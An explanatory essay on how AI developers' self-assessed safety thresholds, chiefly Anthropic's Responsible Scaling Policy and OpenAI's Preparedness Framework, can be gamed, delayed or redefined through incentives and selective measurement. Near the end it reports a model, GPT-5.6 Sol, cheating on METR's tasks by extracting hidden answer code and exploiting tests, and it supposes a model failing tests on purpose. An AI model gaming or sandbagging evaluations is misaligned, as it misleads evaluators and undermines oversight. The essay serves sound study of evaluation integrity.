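# How AI developers can game, delay or redefine the safety triggers they assess themselves

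## What a self-assessed safety trigger is and who controls each step

A self-assessed safety trigger is a rule that requires an AI developer to act when its own assessment finds that a stated condition has been met. The condition is usually a level of ability in the developer's newest models, such as knowing enough biology to help an amateur make a weapon. The required action is usually added protection, such as tighter security or a pause in training. Developers set out these rules in safety frameworks, which are their published policies on severe risks. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

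Suppose a laboratory promises that once AI has doubled the speed of its research, it will move 30 percent of its researchers, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) and computing power to safety work. Its reasoning is that if AI makes models improve faster, the work of understanding and controlling those models has to speed up too. To keep this promise, somebody has to define the threshold, choose and run the tests, judge the results, declare that the laboratory has reached the threshold, and carry out the response. Somebody can also amend the rule at any point.

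### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from about the same time, lists six signatories that had not, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

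Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for a response. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two such levels. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create new routes to such harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. Most developers describe their thresholds in words, but xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores.

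An AI research threshold applies the same idea to AI that automates or speeds up AI development itself. Anthropic says it has one because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. METR found that six of the twelve frameworks cover this risk. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its former pace, probably because of automation. This threshold is harder for outsiders to check than one for biology or hacking. A tester with access to a model can ask it about pathogens, but the evidence of a company's research pace is mainly in the company's own records.

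### The six steps

The company first defines the threshold, and in the invented laboratory the result depends almost entirely on what "doubled" means. Researchers might write twice as much code without the models improving any faster, and Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double progress. The company itself decides such questions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) propose the text and the board approves it. At OpenAI, an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of possible harm on which the thresholds are based. The company also decides how strongly to respond. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended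 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

Next, the laboratory must measure the speed-up. It could survey its staff, time them on tasks with and without AI, or compare benchmark scores across several generations of models. Anthropic leaves this work to internal experts. It used to name the decisive tests in advance, but its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, so in October 2024 it began requiring a written case that a model is far enough from the threshold instead. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI because self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators in the system card for GPT-5.5, the document on that model's testing.

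If the staff survey shows a speed-up of 2.3 and the timed trial shows 1.6, somebody has to decide which number to believe. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to hold it to its public mission. The board and the trust must approve a decision to go ahead only when it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, its leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. These decisions often depend on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI research threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling it out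 took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Declaring that a model has reached a threshold is a separate step from believing it, since managers can believe it without making a formal finding, or declare it before they are sure. OpenAI made a precautionary declaration in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its model Astra. On September 1, after more tests, it made a full declaration in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met on November 10, 2026, in an amendment to its share prospectus. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider the threshold met for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Zinner thinks both statements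 can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

At Anthropic, a declaration also affects when outside review is required. The company publishes risk reports every three to six months, and its policy requires external review only when a report both leaves out important material and covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded has passed the AI research threshold. The trust can request a review sooner. Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum, since METR reviewed the AI research section of the August 2026 report before the November declaration.

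The invented laboratory must then carry out its response, but "30 percent to safety work" doesn't specify what counts as safety work. Training models to follow instructions more reliably could count as either safety work or product work, and managers who stand to lose staff have an interest in which it is. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees implementation, and the company grades its own progress. One of its goals was an internal team or system that finds holes in its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target, based on its own comparison.

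All twelve frameworks that METR counted include a provision for updating them, but only eight include conditions for halting development. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. Its board approves each change after consulting the trust, and Anthropic commits to publishing the new text, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect. METR's *Published company policies* still listed the July version as the newest on November 19, 2026, so Anthropic does not seem to have rewritten the rule in the days after declaring its threshold met. Eleven days after its precautionary declaration on Astra, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework, arguing that stronger models called for a broader approach.

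### Triggers that move research labour

The twelve developers have probably not published a trigger like the invented one, though this is hard to confirm for all of them. METR's list of nine common elements includes security, deployment safeguards and halting development, but not reassigning researchers or computing power. An individual framework could still contain such a promise under another heading.

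Anthropic is the nearest case. Since version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, it has tied its AI research threshold to goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. Next to the threshold, it lists ambitious security research, systematic tests of how Claude behaves, and central logs of all critical AI development, searched by AI systems for suspicious behaviour. This work takes people and computing power, but Anthropic doesn't say what share of either it will get. It calls the Roadmap's contents public goals, not "hard commitments".

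Anthropic's threshold also differs from the invented trigger in that reaching it does not start most of the work. Anthropic says in a footnote that its list of company plans only summarises commitments it has made elsewhere. It had already launched the security projects by April 2026 and met the safeguard-testing goal in October, both before the November declaration. Starting early is good for safety, but it makes it hard to say what the declaration changed, and so hard for an outsider to check whether Anthropic kept its promise.

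Actual transfers of staff to safety work have come from management decisions. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, reported that Anthropic had shifted dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. This was about three weeks after the declaration, but Amodei presented the accompanying delay in training as a voluntary step towards a higher standard. OpenAI offers a partial parallel for computing power. After its August declaration, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and it estimated that monitoring uses an amount equal to roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI had not promised any share in advance.

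### Four kinds of drift

There are four explanations for why a trigger might not produce the action people expected, and they can look much alike from outside. Critics tend to suspect one of them, cheating.

| Kind of drift | In the invented laboratory | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate gaming | Managers know that research has doubled in speed and report only the survey that shows 1.8. | Messages, discarded test runs or testimony showing that they knew |
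| Motivated judgement | Managers sincerely trust the survey that shows 1.8, but would have picked holes in it had it shown 2.2. | Close calls that keep falling the same way; outsiders with the same data who reach another answer |
| Honest correction of a bad rule | Staff discover that the survey counts lines of code and replace it with a better measure. | A defect that outsiders can confirm; a change that predates the result; some corrections that cost the developer something |
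| Open abandonment | The laboratory announces that it will not move the 30 percent, because its rivals would overtake it. | The developer's public statement, set beside the old text |

Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy, from October 2024, looks mostly like honest correction. The company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the second failing, so disclosing it counts in Anthropic's favour. But the company responded to the missed deadline by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That explanation is plausible, but the change was also convenient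 for Anthropic, so the change alone doesn't show why the company made it.

Motivated judgement is harder to detect, and one of the few ways to try is to compare different readings of the same data. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration of its progress at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the company's figures and thought the public version understated the speed-up. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's assessment therefore gives some support to Anthropic's finding, but less to its public description of that finding.

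A developer and its critics can disagree even about whether it has abandoned a commitment, which should be the easiest case to recognise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional form of that promise. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the new version "abandons unilateral commitments" to slow or stop. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a repair, saying that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected and that one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a developer can find a real defect in a promise and respond by giving the promise up.

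Most of the evidence that would distinguish gaming from motivated judgement is inside the company. About once a year Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance, but the review only checks whether staff followed the main procedures. Reviewers could catch a skipped step, but would probably miss it if managers trusted a survey because they liked the answer. Employees are better placed to notice that. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of them and lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously.

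## Why a developer gains from a late or missing declaration

A developer that declares a trigger has been met may have to delay a release, build new safeguards or stop training while its rivals carry on. These burdens come at once and fall mostly on the developer. The declaration can help prevent later harm, but most of that benefit goes to people outside the company. If a model helps somebody release a pathogen, the developer may lose customers and lawsuits, but the people who fall ill lose far more. So a developer can have a commercial reason to declare late even when nobody there wants to deceive anyone.

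### A small model of the decision

An illustration with invented numbers shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose a developer suspects that its newest model has crossed a threshold. Let p be the probability that it has, H the harm that the developer itself would bear if it had crossed and the developer did nothing, and C the cost of declaring. A developer that considers only its own interests declares when

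p × H > C

With C = $100 million and H = $200 million, the developer waits until p reaches 50 percent. Suppose the harm to society as a whole would be $10 billion. One percent of that is $100 million, so society would want a declaration once p passes 1 percent. When p is between 1 and 50 percent, a declaration is worth making for society but not for the developer.

Both results optimistically assume that declaring prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a share s, the condition becomes s × p × H > C. The calculation for society also uses the developer's own figure for C, although part of that cost is business that rivals would gain.

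| Who is deciding, and when | Cost of declaring | Harm counted | Share prevented | Declares above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, original numbers | $100 million | $200 million | 100% | 50% |
| Society, original numbers | $100 million | $10 billion | 100% | 1% |
| Developer, with a cheaper response that protects just as well | $10 million | $200 million | 100% | 5% |
| Developer, with a cheaper response that protects a tenth as well | $10 million | $200 million | 10% | 50% |
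| Society, if rivals would cause 98% of the harm anyway | $100 million | $10 billion | 2% | 50% |

A developer will declare earlier when the response is less burdensome only if the response still protects people. If the burden and the protection both fall to a tenth of what they were, the developer waits just as long as before. If rivals would cause nearly all the harm anyway, society has no more reason than the developer to want an early declaration. Much of the argument over Anthropic's policy is about which of these cases is closest to reality.

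The developer also makes its own estimate of p, usually from poor evidence. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were still ambiguous. When the evidence fits any estimate from 20 to 60 percent, a developer that would rather not declare can choose 45 without lying.

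### Why the promise gets harder to keep

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it looks best when it is made but no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out. Safety promises fit this pattern. Suppose that promising to pause at a certain threshold earns a laboratory $30 million worth of trust and good recruits today, and that pausing would cost $100 million. If there is a 20 percent chance of reaching the threshold, the expected cost is $20 million, so the promise is a good deal. Once the threshold is reached, however, the laboratory has already had most of the benefit and now faces the full cost. It will keep its promise only if breaking it would cost more than $100 million in lost trust.

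Anthropic's first policy, written in 2023, defined the nearer levels of safeguards in detail and deliberately left the later ones mostly undefined. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies that year, later joined Anthropic, and led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his own views, he recalls doubting from the start that a company could protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from state-backed thieves if powerful AI came soon. He still thought the goal was worth agreeing on, and that people would "figure something out" if regulation had not arrived by then. By February 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the protections ready in time without a pause, possibly of years, or something equivalent.

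Some of this was bad luck. Karnofsky points out that the first policy appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak, and regulation would have put the same burden on rivals. But Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says in the comments on the post that he repeatedly predicted Anthropic would change its security requirements before it had to meet them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, says that, as far as he can recall, every AI company that promised an expensive safety measure later "renege[d] as soon as the bill comes due" (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He allows one exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to get an ethics board from Google. This is only his recollection, and Anthropic's record contains a partial counterexample. In May 2025 Anthropic put in place the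 safeguards it calls ASL-3, mainly stronger security and filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. It had promised such safeguards in 2023 and delivered them at what it calls reasonable cost, although thezvi complains that it changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. This suggests that developers can keep moderately expensive promises, but it is weak evidence that they would keep one that could halt the business.

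A pause also costs more as the developer's revenue grows. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher put Anthropic's reported revenue at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate the company takes in $100 million in less than two days, so C in the illustration is probably far too low for a long pause.

Gallagher also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in 2024 that the investors and computing suppliers who pay to train leading models won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Because training such a model costs billions of dollars, even a company with sincere founders would then have to behave like any other business to keep its funding. The reasoning is plausible, but Gallagher doesn't cite a case in which an investor asked a developer to hold back a declaration. She takes Karnofsky's account as a sign that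 the pressure is real, but his replies to critics make clear that he is describing something different.

Pressure from rivals is better documented, because executives talk about it openly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark also quoted by Futurism. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if one developer pauses and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation "has not yet arisen", so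 it was loosening the promise in anticipation.

### Anthropic's account of its own incentives

Karnofsky writes that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that one of the higher thresholds had been reached could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He saw little public benefit in return. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic actually made an unreasonable call.

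In its official announcement, the company did not say that the old policy had given it a reason to avoid declaring, though it added an unfavourable political climate to its reasons for the rewrite. It did say that it could have defined the higher levels of safeguards so loosely that compliance would be easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, nevertheless list the incentive not to declare among the company's justifications.

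Karnofsky's admission that his company felt pressure to understate its models' abilities deserves more weight than his assurance that nobody gave in to it. An employee gains little by admitting such pressure publicly, so he probably did feel it. But any loyal employee would say that nobody gave in, and it is hard for him to know, because people who reach a convenient answer under pressure usually believe it.

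When a commenter said that the admission cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself, Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, the kind that makes people reluctant to admit a mistake, not orders from executives. If he is right, deliberate gaming is less likely, but motivated judgement is not much less likely, because people can judge that way without being ordered to.

### Karnofsky's case for looser commitments

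Karnofsky argues that safety policies should reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain", which in the model means a low C for each unit of harm prevented. He thinks the old requirements for the higher levels did badly by this standard, because a pause by Anthropic alone would badly hurt the company's business and protect almost nobody.

He gives two reasons for thinking that a pause would protect so few people. The first is that some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity, and might find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks some rivals would rather race than hold back together, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would prefer to hold back together but each fears being the only one to do so. The second reason is that a developer may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long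 before anybody can show that they are dangerous, and a company that stopped in between would seem to be raising a false alarm. More than nine months after the ASL-3 decision, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

He also argues that unrealistic targets are poor motivators. Staff worked urgently on ASL-3 because they could see how to finish it, while preparing for the next level felt like a choice between long shots and small improvements that nobody expected to be enough. He compares this to a runner who does better aiming for a personal record than a world record. He thinks rigid targets can also misdirect effort, and that the old policy may have led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of its weights while neglecting duller improvements to general security.

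He argues that people assess risk more honestly when the answer doesn't carry a ruinous penalty. The risk reports required by version 3.0 are supposed to describe the danger, whatever it is. Under the previous rules, he says, the developer's staff would constantly have had to argue either that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards met the standard.

### The replies to Karnofsky

Many critics accept that Anthropic could not have kept the old promise, but object to how its employees had described it. Habryka says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't secure their models against state-backed hackers. The written record partly supports him. When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company,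 answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Hubinger has since said that he was describing what the text required, not promising that it wouldn't change.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, which included a competitor clause that let it lower its safeguards in some circumstances. Habryka replies that if a website assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them, the user has good reason to feel deceived.

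The critics are more convincing on this point. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom thezvi quotes, concedes that many staff presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be, and counts himself among those who acted poorly. He also accepts that the policy played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic is responsible for giving people that impression of the commitments. He disputes only the scale of the damage, saying he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it. But the promise may still have been unwise. Habryka agrees with Karnofsky that the old policy was unworkable, and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it but should still answer for having made it.

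The commenter aysja also objects that Anthropic responded to the pressure by removing the consequences of an honest answer, while the conflict between commercial success and safety will only grow as models improve. Without the promise to pause, the company is also free to release a dangerous model after describing it accurately. In TIME, Chris Painter of METR raised the related worry that without a threshold that forces a halt, no single moment alarms everybody, and the danger can rise gradually without anybody reacting.

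The evidence since then is mixed. Karnofsky's argument implies that Anthropic should declare a threshold met more readily once doing so has lighter consequences, and in November 2026, nine months after the rewrite, the company declared its AI research threshold met. But its models had also improved in those nine months, and it had changed the threshold, so we can't tell from the declaration how much the lighter consequences mattered. The earlier difficulty also remained, since METR thought that even the August risk report understated the speed-up.

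Karnofsky is right that a less burdensome response leads developers to make honest declarations sooner if it protects people about as well. He may well be right about a pause by one company, because rivals could cause much of the same harm. His argument is weaker for safeguards against dangers from Anthropic's own models, such as theft of the weights or sabotage by a model inside the company. Rivals' behaviour affects these dangers less, and a weaker response prevents less harm.

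### What pushes a developer to declare

Developers have made more declarations than they would be expected to if they considered only the burdens of declaring. OpenAI declared that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, even though that level carried the strictest requirements in its framework.

Reputation gives developers one reason to declare that they have crossed a threshold. Karnofsky thinks that most of the old policy's force inside Anthropic came from embarrassment rather than the threat of a halt. Leaders had publicly backed a goal, so any decision that endangered it met resistance. After the company published its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, staff who wanted to relax a filter were told they would have to explain the change in the next update. But outsiders can only punish what they see. They can easily see a developer declare a threshold and then fail to provide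 the safeguards, but they will rarely see one cross the threshold and say nothing. A strict public promise can therefore make silence more attractive. The developer that promised the most can also face the harshest criticism. One reader of thezvi's post was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its promises than OpenAI for never taking safety seriously.

Staff can see more than outsiders. People who joined a company because of its safety policy can object internally, resign or speak publicly, and replacing them is expensive. Karnofsky says that most of these policies' effect depends on some employees taking them seriously. But employees don't always want the strictest rule. Thomas felt something like grief for the original policy and still considered the new one an improvement. Many employees at AI companies also own shares, so a costly pause would hurt them too.

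Legal liability raises H. If courts made the developer in the illustration pay the full $10 billion, it would want to declare at 1 percent, just as society would. Fines have the same effect on a smaller scale. In practice, a victim may struggle to prove that a particular model caused the harm, and no company can pay out more than it is worth, which may be less than the damage from a catastrophe. A declaration also creates a record that the developer knew of the danger. That could worry its lawyers, although internal messages showing that it knew and stayed silent would probably look worse in court. A company selling shares to the public also risks lawsuits from investors if it leaves important facts out of its prospectus, which may help explain why Anthropic's November declaration appeared in one.

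A declaration can also be good advertising. Announcing that a model has dangerous hacking abilities can persuade security firms to buy it, and announcing faster AI research can persuade investors that the company may pull ahead. If this publicity were worth $40 million to the developer in the illustration, the net cost of declaring would fall to $60 million, and the developer would declare once p reached 30 percent instead of 50. If the publicity were worth more than $100 million, the developer would declare however small p was. Publicity can therefore cancel out the incentive to stay silent without making the declaration more accurate, and it is likely to be worth most for abilities that customers want to buy.

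## How a metric degrades once a trigger depends on it

Before the invented laboratory promised to act if its research speed doubled, nobody there had a reason to prefer the timed trial's speed-up of 1.6 to the staff survey's 2.3. Now the laboratory would lose nearly a third of its researchers if it accepted the survey's figure and none if it accepted the trial's, so managers are likely to look harder for faults in the survey.

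A measure becomes less reliable once decisions depend on it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England, described it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Central banks had noticed that the amount of money people and firms held followed interest rates fairly steadily, and they hoped to use that relationship to control the money supply. But the relationship had been observed when nobody was using it for that purpose, and once the authorities tried to, banks and borrowers adapted and it broke down. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, quotes Goodhart's conclusion that such a regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

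Safety triggers are vulnerable to this problem because they rely on proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the danger. Nobody can directly measure how close a company is to losing control of AI that builds AI, so the company counts code, times tasks or surveys its staff. Those numbers may track the danger well enough as long as no trigger depends on them.

### Scores that pay when they stay low

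Most accounts of Goodhart's law concern a score that people want to raise. For example, a school drills its pupils for an exam, and their marks go up although they have learned little. With a safety trigger, the developer benefits from keeping the score below a threshold.

A low score is easier to get than a high one. A school has to do something to raise its marks, but a tester can lower a model's score by making less effort, such as giving it fewer attempts or worse tools. Outsiders are also less likely to question a low score, because customers and rivals have reasons to check a company's boast about its model, while few people check a modest claim.

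The incentive is also strongest near the threshold. A laboratory with a true speed-up of 1.1 can report it honestly without risk of setting off the trigger, because no plausible measurement would reach 2. At 1.9, any choice of method could decide whether the result reaches 2. A laboratory may therefore measure carefully for several years, but that record is weak evidence of how it will behave when the trigger is close.

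Marketing often gives developers a reason to report high scores instead. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect companies to publish strong results on research benchmarks because these help with sales and recruiting, and warn that companies could leave out weak ones. A developer may want a high number for investors and a low one for its safety framework. If it publishes only one, an outsider can't easily tell which motive had more influence.

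*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. It studies measures that somebody maximises, but the distinction applies loosely to triggers. In the weak case, a score below the threshold is no longer much evidence about the danger, while in the strong case, keeping the score low makes the danger worse. For example, if a laboratory counted AI-written code from its logs and its engineers moved their AI work to tools that kept no logs, the count would fall and the safety team would see less of what the models were doing.

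### Four ways a proxy can fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines all four.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy imperfectly matches the goal, so selecting an extreme value of the proxy partly selects for its error. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which produces a tall team but not the best one. A laboratory that measures its speed-up in several ways and reports the lowest result makes the same mistake, since that result probably has the largest downward error. In principle this is the easiest variant to correct, because a statistician who knows the size of the errors can adjust for them. But an outsider can make the adjustment only if the laboratory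 reveals how many measurements it took.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship between a proxy and its target holds in the ordinary range but breaks down outside it. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the number of human researchers at AI companies, because a fall could be a sign of automation. But they warn that the number could stay high or grow as long as some step, such as setting the direction of research, still needs people. A trigger tied to falling headcount might therefore not fire until the company hardly needed its researchers. This failure is hard to foresee because all the past data come from the range in which the proxy worked.

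In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy doesn't cause the goal, so changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the effects of training a model hard towards a proxy for quality, gives answer length as an example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. Similarly, the share of code that AI writes rises as models become more capable. A laboratory could lower that share by having its engineers retype the models' code, but its models would be just as capable.

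Adversarial Goodhart occurs when somebody deliberately manipulates the proxy. The manipulator could be a manager who rewords a survey until the result falls below the threshold, or the model under test. *Scaling Laws* said in 2022 that the models in its experiments were not powerful enough for such strategies, though later ones might be. Four years later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in an outside evaluation that the evaluators could not settle on a score. Such cheating usually raises a score, but a model could also fail a test on purpose to avoid the restrictions that passing would trigger.

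The other three variants need no manipulator. They can occur in a laboratory where everybody is honest.

### Choosing among five honest methods

Suppose that AI has exactly doubled the laboratory's research speed and that its trigger is a 2x speed-up. The laboratory estimates the speed-up in five ways: a staff survey, a timed trial, a count of finished experiments, a comparison of benchmark trends and an estimate of how much less computing power it needs for the same result. All five methods are defensible and unbiased. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the natural-log scale, where twice the true value and half the true value are equally large errors. A single method will then give a value between 1.56 and 2.57 about two-thirds of the time.

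On average, the lowest of five independent draws from a normal distribution falls 1.163 standard deviations below the mean. If the laboratory reports its lowest reading, the typical result is

ln(reported speed-up) = ln(2.0) − 1.163 × 0.25 = 0.402

which corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.5x. For the lowest reading to average 2x, the true speed-up has to satisfy

ln(true speed-up) = ln(2.0) + 1.163 × 0.25 = 0.984

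which gives about 2.7x. The laboratory has turned a trigger at 2x into a trigger at about 2.7x without falsifying any number or changing a word of its policy.

| Methods tried | Average lowest reading when the truth is 2x | True speed-up needed for the lowest reading to average 2x | Chance that the trigger fires at a true 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0x | 2.0x | 50% |
| 2 | 1.7x | 2.3x | 25% |
| 3 | 1.6x | 2.5x | 13% |
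| 5 | 1.5x | 2.7x | 3% |
| 10 | 1.4x | 2.9x | 0.1% |

The last column follows from each method having an even chance of reaching 2x when the true speed-up is 2x. With five methods, all five have to reach 2x, which has a one in 32 chance. If the speed-up doubled every year, it would take about five months to go from 2x to 2.7x.

Few laboratories would openly report the lowest of five numbers, but a milder form of selection has a similar effect. Suppose managers examine the two highest results, find real flaws in both, drop them and average the other three. The average is then typically about 1.7x, and the true speed-up has to reach about 2.3x before the trigger fires. Even if every criticism is correct, the average is biased because the managers didn't examine the three lower results as closely.

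Assuming that the errors are independent may overstate the effect of selecting the lowest reading. If half the variance in the errors were common to all five methods, perhaps because they all relied on the same records, the lowest reading would average about 1.6x and the trigger would fire at about 2.5x. But averaging the readings would not remove the errors they have in common.

A laboratory that wanted publicity could report its highest reading instead. That reading would average 2.7x when the true speed-up was 2x, so the trigger would typically fire at a true speed-up of only 1.5x. Fixing the method in advance, or using the median of all five readings, would favour neither side, although the trigger would still have only an even chance of firing at a true speed-up of exactly 2x.

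Real measurements can be this close to the threshold, as METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic was. If its error were as large as in the example, the true value could easily be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.5.

### Three scores for one model

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can matter. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than it had found in any other public model tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions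 to reveal the contents of hidden tests.

METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimated time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

There is a reasonable argument for each rule. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure seems natural because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task, but this understates its ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success overstates the model's ability if it cheated because it was stuck. Discarding such attempts seems neutral, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

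Suppose a developer had set a trigger at 50 hours. Under the standard rule, the model would be below the trigger, since the top of the confidence interval is 40 hours. If the developer threw out the cheating attempts or counted them as successes, the model would be above it. The confidence interval describes the uncertainty that remains after somebody has chosen a scoring rule, so a narrow interval doesn't prevent a developer from choosing the rule that gives the result it wants.

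The score could also change without any change in the model. METR thinks that the prompts in its testing software and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Clearer instructions might lead the model to solve more tasks honestly, which would raise its score under the standard rule, while instructions that left more room for cheating would lower it. The standard rule also gives a lower time horizon to a model that exploits more bugs in its environment, even though such a model may be harder to control.

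METR published all three numbers and said that none was a robust measurement. It then relied on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had given it, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. From these it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That seems a sensible reading of the evidence, but it rests on judgement rather than on the time horizon. A trigger based only on the time horizon would have left the developer to choose among three incompatible estimates.

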